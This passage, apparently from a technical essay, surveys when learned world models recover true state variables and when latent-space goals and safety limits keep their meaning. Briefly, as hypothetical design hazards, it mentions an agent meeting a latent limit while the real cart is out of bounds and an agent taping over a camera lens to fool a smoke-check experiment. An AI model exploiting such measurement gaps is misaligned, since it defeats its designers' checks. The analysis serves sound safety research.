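It may also be hard to tell which coordinates are redundant. A change of coordinates can mix w into p, making the latent state (p + w, v, w). The rule "first coordinate at most 10" now restricts p + w. From rest, a single push of −0.6 sets w to −3, after which the rule accepts a cart at 12 m. An agent could therefore push in a way that satisfies the rule while the cart is still out of bounds. Kalman remarked that one usually can't identify the redundant parts without first changing variables.

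A redundant part of a model can also be unstable. Kalman described this for analog computers, which simulate systems with electrical circuits. Noise enters an unobservable part of the circuit and grows there without affecting the output, until the computer exceeds its working range and fails. In a latent state, rounding errors could grow similarly until a redundant coordinate exceeded its safety limit and stopped the robot for no physical reason.

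### Data from a narrow policy

Kalman's theorem assumes that the whole impulse response is known. But an agent learns from recordings of what it or someone else did, and these may not be varied enough to determine the system.

Suppose all the recordings come from a cautious driver who always brakes by half the current velocity, so that u[t] = −v[t]/2. The velocity then halves at every step. The true rule is v[t+1] = v[t] + u[t], but for any number c the rule

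v[t+1] = ((1 + c)/2) v[t] + c u[t]

fits the recordings perfectly. With c = 1 it is the true rule. With c = 0, the cart slows down by itself and pushing has no effect. With c = −1, pushes work backwards. No change of coordinates turns one of these models into another. They describe different systems that happen to agree as long as this driver is in control.

A planner that uses the model with c = 0 can exceed a position limit even though the model's position coordinate is correct. If the cart is at 5 m with a velocity of 2 and the limit is 10 m, the model predicts that the cart will coast through 7 m, 8 m and 8.5 m and never pass 9 m, so the planner does not brake. The real cart coasts through 7 m and 9 m and reaches 11 m on the third step. Testing the model on new recordings of the same driver would show no error.

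Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues (2005), in *A note on persistency of excitation*, give a condition on the inputs that rules this out. An input sequence is persistently exciting of order K if no fixed linear relation holds among every K successive inputs. The cautious driver's inputs fail this condition already at order 2, because each input is half the one before.

Willems and colleagues consider a controllable system with n state variables whose input is persistently exciting of order L + n. They prove that every L-step stretch of inputs and outputs the system can produce is a weighted sum of recorded L-step stretches. If L is large enough, the recording determines the laws of the system completely. For the cart, L = 3 is enough. This requires excitation of order 5, which nine noise-free time steps with random pushes would provide.

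The result applies to linear, controllable systems without noise, but the condition cannot be weakened within that class. Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025), in *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma*, prove that for any less exciting input, some controllable system has a starting state from which the recording fails to determine the system. With a single input, nearly every controllable system has a starting state from which the recorded inputs and states lack the required rank. If the input's order of excitation is even lower than L, as it is for the cautious driver, the recording is insufficient from every starting state, according to *A note on input signal generators* (2026).

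A specific system may need much less data. Shakouri and colleagues note that a shorter recording can be enough if the experimenter watches the outputs and chooses each input accordingly. In the braking example, one extra push of size e changes the next velocity by c·e, which reveals c. But this requires making the push, which designers may have good reason not to allow near a limit on force or speed.

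Too little excitation also affects latent models learned from costs. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) analyses an algorithm that learns a latent state by predicting cumulative costs in a linear control task. Early in each run, the inputs have not yet affected every part of the state, so the data only partly identify the latent model, and the learned model may be unstable. The algorithm still finds a near-optimal controller, but the guarantee is weaker as a result.

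### What a low prediction error certifies

In the best case, a linear model predicts perfectly on data with sufficient excitation. Its latent state z then contains everything about the system that is both controllable and observable. If the goal quantity is a linear function w·x of that part of the state, some linear readout of z recovers it exactly. So low prediction error can be evidence that the latent state contains the goal quantity, the first requirement, provided the sensors determine that quantity.

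Accurate prediction is not evidence that the designers know the readout, which is the second requirement. In the transformed cart model, position is z₁ − z₂ and velocity is z₂, so the correct version of the rule is z₁ − z₂ ≤ 10. The designers can find the readout for position by inspecting C′, because the sensor reports position. They have no comparable way to find the readout for velocity. If they don't know the cart's equations, they need other information, such as a few measurements with a speedometer.

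Training the model to predict the cost as well as the readings narrows the ambiguity but may not remove it. Many control tasks use a quadratic cost, and if this is the squared length of the latent state, rotating the latent state doesn't change the cost. The sequel to the cost-prediction study, *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026), identifies this as a problem for methods modelled on MuZero, a game-playing program whose latent state is trained to predict rewards rather than images. If such a method learns its dynamics by predicting only one step ahead, it may not use the same coordinates consistently. The paper recommends predicting several steps ahead or aligning the coordinates another way. This makes the coordinates consistent within one model, but a second training run could still produce a rotated version.

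## When does a neural world model recover the true variables?

For linear systems, perfect prediction on sufficiently varied data determines the latent state up to an invertible matrix. But camera images are not a linear function of the state. When a cup moves a centimetre to the left, some pixels change completely and most don't change at all, so an encoder that takes in images has to undo an unknown nonlinear function g. The classic result about this problem is negative.

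### Independence is not enough

Researchers first studied the problem without time or actions, under the name nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA). Suppose the world state s consists of statistically independent variables and the sensor readings are o = g(s), where g is smooth and invertible but unknown. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that without further limits on g, infinitely many encoders have independent outputs, so an encoder with independent outputs has not necessarily found the variables in s.

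One way to construct another solution is a rotation whose angle depends on distance. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent variables with a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now turn every point (s₁, s₂) around the origin by 180° times its distance from the origin:

m(s) = R(π‖s‖) s

Here R(θ) is a rotation by the angle θ. The map m rotates each circle around the origin rigidly. The Gaussian density is constant on each circle, so m(s), like s, consists of two independent standard Gaussian variables. But m scrambles the coordinates. If s₂ = 0 and s₁ takes the values 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the first coordinate of m(s) is 0, −1, 0 and 2. Suppose s₁ is a position that must stay below 1 and the encoder outputs m(s). A position of 1.5 then satisfies the rule "first coordinate below 1".

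The same problem arises with non-Gaussian variables. If g is linear, independence identifies the variables as long as at most one is Gaussian, a well-known result that *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) restates. With a nonlinear g, non-Gaussianity no longer helps, because a nonlinear function of a single variable can give it any distribution, as *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) points out. So an encoder can transform each variable to be Gaussian, rotate the results and apply the inverse transformations. The outputs are independent and have the original distributions, but each mixes several true variables.

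Darmois published a more drastic construction in 1952, according to *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023). The first component is the brightness of any pixel, x₁. The second is the rank of another pixel's brightness, x₂, among all images with the same x₁, from 0 for the darkest to 1 for the brightest. This rank is uniformly distributed whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁. By the test of independence, any pixel's brightness could therefore count as one of the true variables of the kitchen.

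The same problem arises when a model only has to separate groups of variables. *SplitJEPA* (2026) proves that observations alone do not determine how to divide a latent state into a constant part and a varying part.

### Degrees of recovery

Later theorems add assumptions about how the world changes over time, and they guarantee different degrees of recovery. The table lists four, from weakest to strongest. The examples are possible latent coordinates for a cart whose true variables are position p and velocity v, both scaled to variance 1.

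| Residual ambiguity | Relation of z to the true state s | A possible latent coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth reparameterization | z = φ(s), with φ any smooth invertible function | p + v² |
| Linear map | z = As, with A any invertible matrix | 3p − 2v |
| Rotation or reflection | z = Qs, with QᵀQ = I | 0.6p + 0.8v |
| Signed permutation | Each coordinate is one true variable or its negative | −v |

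In all four cases the latent state contains every goal quantity that depends on s, so the first requirement holds. The cases differ in how much the designers must still learn about the readout. With 512 variables, a rotation leaves 130,816 numbers to determine, about half as many as a linear map, while a signed permutation leaves only the order and signs of the variables.

V-JEPA 2, the video model from the first section, is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA learns by predicting the latent state of one observation from that of a related one, without reconstructing any image. Prediction alone hardly constrains the latent coordinates. *Social-JEPA* (2026) shows that, as in a linear model, an error-free JEPA stays error-free when any invertible matrix transforms its latent states, if the predictor changes to match. The same holds for any invertible function. An encoder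 that maps all images to a single point also makes no errors, so designers add a second term to the training objective to prevent this collapse. The recent recovery theorems depend on that term.

### Nonlinear features are harder to predict

LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, prevents collapse by pushing the distribution of latent states towards a standard Gaussian. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, analyse an idealized version of this training:

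minimize E‖z′ − z‖² subject to z ~ N(0, I)

Here z and z′ are the latent states of two related observations, such as consecutive video frames, and E is the average over all such pairs. The world state has n independent standard Gaussian variables, each of which drifts between frames according to

s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between consecutive values, so it is close to 1 in a slowly changing world.

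Because each latent coordinate has variance 1, bringing z and z′ close together means maximizing the correlation between a coordinate's consecutive values. A coordinate equal to s has correlation ρ. For a coordinate proportional to s² − 1, the formula for s′ gives

E[s′² − 1 | s] = ρ²(s² − 1),

so its correlation is only ρ². The corresponding cubic, s³ − 3s, has correlation ρ³, and so on. These functions are the Hermite polynomials, and every function of s with mean 0 and finite variance is a weighted sum of them. If a coordinate has a share w₁ of its variance in the linear part, w₂ in the quadratic part and so on, its correlation is

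w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ

with equality only if w₁ = 1. The same holds for functions of several variables. With ρ = 0.9, a linear coordinate adds 0.2 to the loss, while a coordinate that is half linear and half quadratic adds 0.29.

At the minimum, every coordinate of z is therefore a linear function of s. A linear map that turns one standard Gaussian into another must be a rotation or a reflection, so z = Qs. The scrambling map m satisfies the Gaussian constraint but doesn't reach the minimum, because it turns neighbouring states by different angles, which moves them apart. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, taking some standard lemmas as given. They also prove that planning in the rotated coordinates works as well as planning in the true ones if rotation doesn't change the cost.

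Their second theorem states that the Gaussian is the only distribution for which this works, among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and a distribution that stays the same over time. If a variable with density p changes in small random steps of constant size, its most predictable function φ satisfies

φ″ + (log p)′ φ′ = −λφ

for some constant λ. If φ is linear, φ″ is zero and φ′ is constant, so (log p)′ must be linear. Then log p is quadratic, which makes p Gaussian. For any other density, the most predictable function still rises or falls steadily with the variable, but on a distorted scale. This reverses the situation in linear ICA, where Gaussian variables are the ones that can't be separated.

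Real training only comes close to the minimum. Suppose the loss exceeds it by δ and the covariance matrix of z differs from the identity by at most ε. Then for some rotation or reflection Q,

E‖z − Qs‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

When ε is 0, the minimum loss is 2(1 − ρ)n, so a loss 5% above it gives D = 0.05n/ρ. With two variables and ρ = 0.9, the squared error is at most about 0.12, or 6% of the state's total variance. However, calculating δ requires knowing ρ, which describes the hidden state.

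### What the experiments recovered

Klindt and colleagues generated Gaussian states with 2 to 1,024 variables, scrambled them with an invertible neural network and trained an encoder on the scrambled observations. They measured R², the share of the variance in the true variables that a linear readout explains. R² was between 0.73 and 0.78 for a readout from the scrambled observations, and above 0.999 for a readout from the latent state, whatever the number of variables. VICReg, a regularizer that only makes coordinates uncorrelated with equal variance, did equally well. InfoNCE, which pushes apart the latent states of unrelated observations, reached 0.95 with two variables but only 0.72 with 1,024. The test was favourable because the encoder had the same architecture as the scrambling network.

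The second test used images of a simulated arm with two joints. When the researchers drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process in the theorem, R² reached 0.95. When they instead trained on recordings of the same arm under a goal-directed policy, a linear function of the true angles explained at most half the variance of the latent state. With frames taken two steps apart, a linear readout recovered the first joint with an R² of 0.73 and the second with an R² of 0.01. That readout would have been almost useless for enforcing a limit on the second joint's angle.

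Klindt and colleagues note that these recordings break several assumptions, including that all variables have the same ρ. If the first variable has correlation ρ₁ and the second ρ₂, then the square of the first has correlation ρ₁², and training favours it over the second variable whenever ρ₁² > ρ₂. At two steps, the joints had correlations of 0.999 and 0.996. The square of 0.999 is 0.998, which is larger than 0.996, so a quadratic function of the first joint would be easier to predict than the second joint's angle. At 32 steps, the correlations were 0.959 and 0.928. The square of 0.959 is 0.920, which is smaller than 0.928, and R² for the second joint was 0.81. This comparison is rough because the data were not Gaussian, but it is consistent with which joint the encoder lost.

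### When the agent acts

The LeJEPA theorem covers a world that drifts by itself. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extend it to an agent that acts. The state now follows

s′ = As + Ba + ξ

where a is the action and ξ is Gaussian noise. The encoder again has to produce standard Gaussian latent states, and a predictor estimates the next latent state from the current one and the action. States and actions in the recordings are jointly Gaussian, and the state's distribution stays the same from step to step.

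Their first condition concerns R, the covariance matrix of As + Ba, which is the predictable part of the next state. Every direction in the state space has a total variance of 1, so an eigenvalue of 0.8 means that 80% of the variance in that direction is predictable. For a quadratic or higher feature, the predictable share is at most the square of the largest eigenvalue. The condition is therefore that the representation margin

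λmin(R) − λmax(R)²

is positive, so that even the least predictable true direction is more predictable than any nonlinear feature. If the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.7, the margin is 0.7 − 0.64 = 0.06 and the condition holds. With 0.8 and 0.5 it is 0.5 − 0.64 = −0.14 and the condition fails. Making a variable harder to predict can thus remove the guarantee for the whole state. This could matter for a kitchen robot if the burner flame flickers unpredictably while the furniture stands still.

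A negative margin removes the guarantee, but the encoder may still recover the state. Zhang and colleagues fixed one eigenvalue at 0.6 and raised the other from 0.1 to 0.6, which makes the margin positive above 0.36. The errors fell smoothly across that value, possibly because the Gaussian constraint already excludes the simplest competitors. For example, s₁ and s₁² − 1 can't both be coordinates, because s₁² − 1 is not Gaussian. As a positive margin shrinks towards zero, the guarantee weakens, because the error bound for a given excess loss grows in inverse proportion to the margin.

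The second condition concerns the actions. For each state, compute how much the recorded actions vary once that state is given, average this over states, and take the direction of action with the least variation. Its variance is the action-excitation margin, κ. The cautious driver from the previous section has κ = 0, because the velocity fully determines the braking. If both margins are positive, every encoder and predictor that minimize the loss satisfy

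z = Qs and P(z, a) = Q(As + Ba)

with the same Q, so the model also predicts the average effect of actions nobody recorded.

That holds at the exact minimum, but close to it, when κ is small, a model can have large errors that barely raise its prediction error on the recorded data. Suppose the model misjudges the effect of one unit of action by 0.1, and the recorded actions deviate from the driver's habit with a standard deviation of 0.1. This adds 0.0001 to the mean squared prediction error, which is easy to miss among the noise. If a planner then tries actions that deviate with a standard deviation of 1, the added error is 0.01, a hundred times as large. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that for any δ > 0 there is a predictor with an excess error of δ on the recorded behaviour and δ/κ on actions that vary by one unit in every direction. If the recorded actions contain exploration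 noise of standard deviation σ, then κ = σ² and the error grows by a factor of 1/σ². The proof shows that errors this large are possible but sets no upper limit, so a trained model with the same training error may do better or worse.

Zhang and colleagues ran experiments with two-dimensional states, four nonlinear observation functions and 100,000 recorded transitions per run. With σ = 0, the models predicted the recorded behaviour well but were far off for other actions. As with the cautious driver, it was impossible to tell from the recordings what the state does by itself and what the action adds. The encoder's error stayed low throughout, so it wasn't the cause. They also had a planner choose among 210 action sequences to reach 180 goals. When σ was small, the planner often ended far from the predicted endpoint. This error almost disappeared when the recorded actions varied widely.

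### Resolving the rotation

A world model that recovers the true variables only up to a rotation can mix them together in each latent coordinate. Suppose a robot has to slide a cup to the left without moving the knife beside it. If two latent coordinates are (cup + knife)/√2 and (cup − knife)/√2, changing just one of them moves both objects.

More data of the same kind can't distinguish the latent state z from a rotated version Uz. The standard Gaussian density depends only on the distance from the origin, so z and Uz have exactly the same distribution for any rotation U. Rotation also preserves the distance between consecutive latent states. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no test based only on the distribution of the latent states can detect the rotation, and takes the missing information from how the observations depend on each variable.

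A variable's dependency footprint is the set of observed values it affects, such as a set of pixels. Say the cup's position affects 40 pixels and the knife's position affects 30 others. With one coordinate per object, there are 70 dependencies between coordinates and pixels. If both coordinates mix the two objects, each affects all 70 pixels, for a total of 140 dependencies. The method therefore searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies.

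Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another. If a lamp affects all 100 pixels of a small image and the cup affects 40 of them, the unmixed coordinates have 140 dependencies and the mixed ones have 200. Earlier conditions, such as the one in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, exclude cases where one footprint contains another. But if two variables affect exactly the same pixels, as the hue and brightness of a single flame might, counting dependencies can't separate them, because the mixed coordinates affect the same pixels as the unmixed ones.

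Zheng and colleagues prove that the rotation with the fewest dependencies recovers the true variables, up to reordering and sign flips, if all footprints differ and the variables' effects on an observed value never cancel exactly. The no-cancellation condition excludes observations that are a purely linear function of several variables. In their experiments, a nonlinear share of about 10% was enough for good recovery.

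The algorithm runs after ordinary training. It samples latent states, fits a linear regression from latent states to observations in the neighborhood of each sample, and rotates the latent coordinates to make the regression coefficients as sparse as possible. It minimizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values because that is easier to optimize than the number of nonzero coefficients. It doesn't need labels or a network that reconstructs images.

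Zheng and colleagues scored the result by matching each true variable with one latent coordinate and averaging the absolute correlations. On images from 3DShapes, a renderer for simple scenes with six variables such as wall colour and object size, the rotation raised this score from 0.640 to 0.921. R² for a linear readout from the whole latent state stayed at 0.861 because a rotation loses no information. On scenes with eight moving objects, the score rose from 0.591 to 0.961. Conventional methods that use only the latent states left the variables nearly as mixed as before.

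Unmixing the coordinates also makes it easier to fit readouts from few labels. In the scenes with moving objects, the researchers used a handful of labelled examples to pick one coordinate for each variable and fit a scale for it. The rotation raised the R² of these readouts from −0.14, which is worse than guessing the average, to 0.90. However, the method can't repair a poor encoder. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, a linear readout from the whole latent state reached an R² of only about 0.53, and the matching score after rotation was about 0.60. All these tests used simulated or rendered scenes, with no physical robot.

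A world model can also recover the true variables when the agent's actions are varied enough. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) assumes that the agent has at least 2n + 1 actions for n variables, and that these change the variables' transition probabilities in sufficiently different ways. A robot with ten state variables would need 21 such actions. If the training objective rewards both accurate prediction and varied latent states, each latent coordinate is then an invertible function of exactly one true variable. The state need not be Gaussian. The scale remains unknown, so if one coordinate encodes the pan's temperature, someone still has to find out which value corresponds to 250 °C.

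### How realistic are the assumptions?

The LeJEPA theorem requires exactly as many latent coordinates as there are true variables. Nobody knows that number for a kitchen, and *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) notes that real latent states have far more dimensions than the world state they are supposed to represent. The Gaussian constraint forces the extra coordinates to vary too, so they must encode something, such as nonlinear functions of the true variables. The constraint also doesn't determine which directions contain the true state. Klindt and colleagues point out that when there are too few coordinates, it doesn't determine which variables the encoder keeps. The evidence on extra coordinates is encouraging but limited. In scenes with eight variables and up to 32 latent coordinates, Zheng and colleagues used the dependencies to find the right eight-dimensional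 subspace, then recovered the variables almost as well as a rotation fitted with labels.

The assumption that the variables are Gaussian is more doubtful. A burner that is either on or off is not Gaussian, and neither is the temperature of a pan that spends most of the day at room temperature. Klindt and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that quantities relevant to a task often sum up many small influences, which tends to produce a Gaussian, but they concede that observations alone can't show whether hidden variables are Gaussian. The distribution also has to stay the same over time, which it doesn't while a pan heats up or when the agent changes its behaviour.

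The true variables can also be recovered under some other distributions, if the designers know which one to use. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) proves recovery up to a rotation or reflection when states are spread evenly over a sphere and training pushes the latent states towards the same distribution. The result extends to some other curved spaces, including the torus formed by the angles of two freely turning joints. It is consistent with Klindt and colleagues' proof that the Gaussian is unique, which applies to states in ordinary flat space. In experiments, training towards a distribution of the wrong shape distorted the latent state.

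The exact theorems also describe the best possible encoder given unlimited data. Klindt and colleagues' error bound covers imperfect training, but it limits only the average error over the training distribution and doesn't specify how much data is needed. An average squared error of 0.1 could mean perfect recovery in 99% of situations and an error of more than three standard deviations in the remaining 1%. For a temperature limit, that 1% could be the situations in which the pan overheats.

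Finally, the theorems assume that the observation determines the state. Zhang and colleagues say they make g invertible to separate the problem of coordinates from the loss of information in the sensors. Liu, Huang and Shi add that exact recovery is generally impossible without this assumption. A single image of a moving cart fails the condition because it doesn't show the cart's velocity, and even several frames may not be enough to determine the temperature of an iron pan. The theorems therefore assume what the observability tests were meant to establish, which is the first requirement for trusting a latent objective.

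The training loss may be the same whether or not the assumption holds. Suppose a world has ten independent variables with ρ = 0.9, one of them (the temperature) is invisible, and the regularizer only keeps the ten latent coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1. The best encoder represents the nine visible variables, at a loss of 0.2 each, and fills the tenth coordinate with a quadratic function of them, at a loss of 0.38, for a total of 2.18. An encoder that recovers all ten variables in a world where all ten are visible and ρ = 0.891 has the same total loss.

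## Which goals keep their meaning when the coordinates are arbitrary?

Training fixes a latent state only up to some set of coordinate changes: any invertible matrix for a linear model that predicts perfectly, any rotation or reflection for an ideal LeJEPA encoder. Designers who write a goal as a formula in z don't know which of these versions their training run has produced. The formula therefore has a definite meaning only if it gives the same value in every version:

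U(Tz) = U(z) for every coordinate change T that the data leave open.

If this fails for some T, two encoders that fit the training data equally well assign different values to the same world state. The designers then need outside information, such as labelled examples, to tell which one they have.

Fewer goals keep their meaning when the data leave more about the coordinates undetermined. In this table, each row includes everything in the rows above it, and the true variables have mean 0 and variance 1.

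| What the data leave open | What all versions agree on | A goal that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth reparameterization | Whether two states are the same | Restore exactly the photographed scene |
| Linear map | Midpoints and straight lines | Get halfway from one photographed scene to another |
| Rotation or reflection | Distances and angles | Get as close as possible to the photographed scene |
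| Signed permutation | The sizes of the coordinates, but not which is which | Keep every variable within three standard deviations of its average |

The table doesn't include a limit on one particular variable, such as the pan's temperature. Rotations can turn any latent state into any other of the same length, so a rotation-invariant function of a single state can depend only on the length ‖z‖, which measures how unusual the whole situation is. A function of two states can also use the distance between them, which is why goal images are so useful.

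### Planning in rotated coordinates

Suppose the encoder outputs z = Qs for some unknown rotation Q. A photograph of the desired scene then becomes z_g = Qs_g, and

‖z − z_g‖ = ‖Q(s − s_g)‖ = ‖s − s_g‖.

The rotation cancels because the same encoder processed both images. If the designers entered the goal's coordinates by hand instead, the robot would head for the state Qᵀz_g, which they didn't choose and couldn't identify.

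A threshold on one latent coordinate loses its meaning when the latent space is rotated, for the same reason that the cart's position limit failed in a transformed model. If the cart's first latent coordinate is 0.6p + 0.8v, where p is position and v is velocity, a threshold on that coordinate limits a mixture of the two.

Klindt and colleagues proved a theorem about planning in the favourable case. It assumes that the latent state is a rotation of the true state (z = Qs), that the latent dynamics are the true dynamics in rotated coordinates, and that rotation doesn't change the cost of any step. The best plan in latent space is then also the best plan in the world, with the same expected cost. This is because, for any fixed sequence of actions, the simulated latent states have exactly the same distribution as the rotated true states, so each step, and therefore the whole sequence, has the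 same expected cost in both spaces.

The theorem takes the latent dynamics as given. Zhang and colleagues' result on controlled world models supplies them only when they are linear with Gaussian noise and the actions are sufficiently varied.

Klindt and colleagues also list applications that are invariant only in a loose sense. One is to minimize a weighted sum w·z, with weights chosen in the learned coordinates. Rotation changes this objective. Since w·Qs = (Qᵀw)·s, a planner that minimizes it acts optimally for the weights Qᵀw on the real state, which the designers didn't intend and don't know. In the cart example above, if they put all the weight on the first coordinate to penalize position, the objective would mostly penalize velocity.

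A goal can have a definite meaning and still be the wrong goal. The theorem's variables all have variance 1, so latent distance measures each of them in its own standard deviations. If the pan's temperature typically varies by 60 °C and the cup's position by 20 cm, an error of 6 °C counts as much as an error of 2 cm. Latent distance also includes variables that are irrelevant to the task, such as those describing a chair in the background of the photograph.

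### When the match is only linear

Distance loses its meaning if the encoder recovers the state up to an invertible matrix that is not a rotation. Suppose the goal is at the origin and the encoder stretches the first variable tenfold, so that z = diag(10, 1) s.

| Error in the true state | True squared distance | Latent squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in the first variable | 1 | 100 |
| 9 in the second variable | 81 | 81 |

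A planner choosing between these two outcomes picks the second, although it is nine times as far from the goal. The cost is still zero only at the goal, so the distortion does no harm if the planner can find a way to reach it exactly. The distortion matters when the goal is out of reach or the planner has to judge partial progress.

There is a standard repair. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the latent states over some fixed set of recordings, and use

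(z − z_g)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − z_g).

Multiplying z by any invertible matrix also changes Σ, so the corrected distance stays the same. If the true variables are uncorrelated with variance 1, the latent variances in the example are 100 and 1, and the corrected distances are 1 and 81. Training that forces the latent covariance to be the identity applies this correction in advance. But the variables' relative weights now depend on the recordings, so a different data-collection policy would give a different goal.

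Klindt and colleagues tested their planning result on the simulated two-joint arm. They encoded 30 pairs of start and goal images and divided the straight line between each pair's latent states into 15 steps. For each point, they found the closest of 10,000 held-out images and noted its joint angles. They divided the length of the resulting path by the direct distance between the start and goal angles, so a straight path scores 1.

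Paths from the encoder trained on Gaussian joint angles were statistically indistinguishable from paths drawn directly in the true angles. Paths from the encoder trained on recordings of a goal-directed policy took detours. Across all the trained encoders, paths were shorter when linear recovery of the angles was better.

This test is narrower than the theorem requires. It involves no actions or learned dynamics, and it can't distinguish a rotation from any other invertible linear map, because they all send straight lines to straight lines. An encoder that stretched one joint angle tenfold would pass the test and still mislead a planner that minimizes distance.

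### Coordinates that are predictions

A different approach is to give the coordinates a meaning from the start. In 2001, Littman, Sutton and Singh, in *Predictive Representations of State*, proposed describing a system's state entirely by predictions about tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation (PSR) is a list of such predictions from which one can compute the prediction for every other test. In a linear PSR,

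P(t | h) = p(h) · m_t

where h is the history so far, p(h) is the list of predictions after that history, and m_t is a fixed list of weights for the test t.

Their example system has five positions in a row. The action "float" moves it one step left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the rightmost position. The observation is 1 if a reset happens when the system is already at the right end, and 0 otherwise. Immediately after a reset, another reset is certain to show 1. After one or two floats the probability is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. A hidden-state model tracks a probability for each of the five positions, and it may number them in any order. A PSR tracks quantities such as "the probability that a reset would now show 1", which is the same number for anyone who estimates it correctly.

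Littman and colleagues prove that a linear PSR never needs more tests than the smallest hidden-state model has states. They represent each test as a row listing its probability of success from every hidden state. They keep adding tests as long as each new row is linearly independent of the earlier ones. These rows correspond to C, CA and CA² in the observability matrix.

The choice of tests is not unique, as *Predictive State Representations* (2012) points out, but the probability of any given test doesn't depend on that choice. The kitchen robot's designers could therefore require that a drop of oil, if put on the pan, would have less than a 1% chance of visibly smoking. That rule means the same thing in every accurate PSR, and the robot can obey it without dripping oil on the pan each time. *Successor Feature Sets* (2021) emphasizes that a PSR's predictions, unlike the states in a hidden-state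 model, concern experiments that someone could conduct.

Practical versions partly give up this advantage. *Predictive State Temporal Difference Learning* (2010) tracks a small number of learned combinations of predictions. It finds them with a matrix decomposition, much as system identification finds a linear model's state, so the coordinates are arbitrary again. But the recordings include test outcomes, so engineers can fit a readout for any test the recordings cover without human labels.

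### What no test reveals

A PSR represents only what affects future observations, so it can leave out information that a reward depends on. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) shows that a linear PSR can express a reward on hidden states exactly if and only if the reward, as a function of the hidden state, is a linear combination of the tests' success probabilities.

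An agent that carries loads along a corridor of five cells illustrates the failure. It earns a reward for loading at one end when empty and for unloading at the other end when loaded. It can see whether it is at either end or in between, but not whether it has a load. There are ten hidden states, yet five tests predict all observations because the load never affects what the agent sees. In any given cell, the tests have the same success probabilities whether the agent is loaded or empty, so the best linear approximation of the reward averages the two states' rewards. Under that approximation, an agent can collect half the reward at one end of the corridor without carrying anything across.

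The agent could keep track of its load by remembering which end it visited last. The predictive state omits this memory because it doesn't help predict any future observation. It omits the position of the cart with only a velocity sensor for the same reason. Baisero and Amato found that many problems in a standard public collection also have rewards that a PSR can't express. They extend PSRs to predict rewards as well as observations, which works if someone supplies the reward function on the hidden states.

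### Rewards the agent could check

An agent could estimate some rewards by running an experiment, perhaps one that takes a lot of resources, even though it doesn't see them at every step. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) precisely defines this class of goals.

Some restriction is necessary. Suppose an agent has two actions and always observes the same thing. Under one hypothesis, only the first action earns a reward of 1, and under the other, only the second does. No amount of experience helps the agent choose. If the hypotheses are equally likely, both actions have an expected reward of 0.5. Replacing the hidden reward with this expected value would make the agent seem to do as well as possible, although an agent that knew the truth would earn 0.5 more per step on average.

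Kosoy's remedy is to attach rewards to instrumental states. An instrumental state specifies, for every action, the probability of each observation and the instrumental state that follows it. Two situations share an instrumental state exactly when no policy could distinguish them statistically. An instrumental state is in effect the complete list of test predictions, and a PSR is a finite summary of that list.

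An instrumental reward function has to be continuous and affine (the reward of a probabilistic mixture is the same mixture of the rewards) on these states. Suppose a robot can open one of two cupboards, and the noise scares away any mouse in the other. In one kitchen, a single mouse is equally likely to be in either cupboard. In another, either both cupboards hold a mouse or neither does, with equal probability. In both kitchens, the robot finds a mouse half the time whichever cupboard it opens, so the two kitchens are in the same instrumental state. A reward of 1 when both cupboards hold a mouse has an expected value of 0 in the first kitchen and 0.5 in the second, so it can't be a function of the instrumental state. A reward equal to the number of mice averages 1 in both, so it qualifies.

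Continuity rules out goals that depend on the unlimited future, such as a light never coming on. No finite experiment could determine, even approximately, whether such a goal is met.

Kosoy's second definition starts from experiments. An experiment consists of a policy that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, and a bounded score for the record the policy produces. The reward of a state is the average score the experiment would get if it started there. Kosoy proves that the two definitions are equivalent, so every continuous affine reward has an experiment that estimates it without bias. For example, to estimate the number of mice, the robot opens a cupboard at random and scores 2 if it finds a mouse and 0 otherwise.

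The experiment measures the state that exists when the experiment begins, and may destroy that state. In Kosoy's main example, an agent uses levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. The agent has to learn from occasional looks and then keep the shutter closed, so it never sees the paperclips it ends up with.

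Kosoy also proves a bound on regret, the expected reward an agent loses because it doesn't know its environment at the start. The bound applies when the agent sees the full state but doesn't know how the state affects the reward. For instance, a robot that sorts balls by weight can tell gold from silver but may have to weigh a ball to find out which metal is heavier. The bound's leading term depends on how long such an experiment takes, how much the starting state can affect long-run reward, and how complex the set of possible reward functions is. The proof assumes that every mistake can be reversed.

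The framework therefore handles the agent's own destruction badly. A bodyguard robot may have to block a bullet to save someone's life. If it receives only one fixed signal after its destruction, every future in which it is destroyed is the same instrumental state, so the reward can't depend on whether the person survived.

A goal defined by an experiment keeps its meaning under any change of latent coordinates, but the agent can still tamper with the experiment. If the experiment is "look at the pan and check for smoke", the agent can change the result by putting tape over the lens. The designers have to choose an experiment that starts by removing the tape and still works after anything else the agent might do.

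### Rewards that somebody has to monitor

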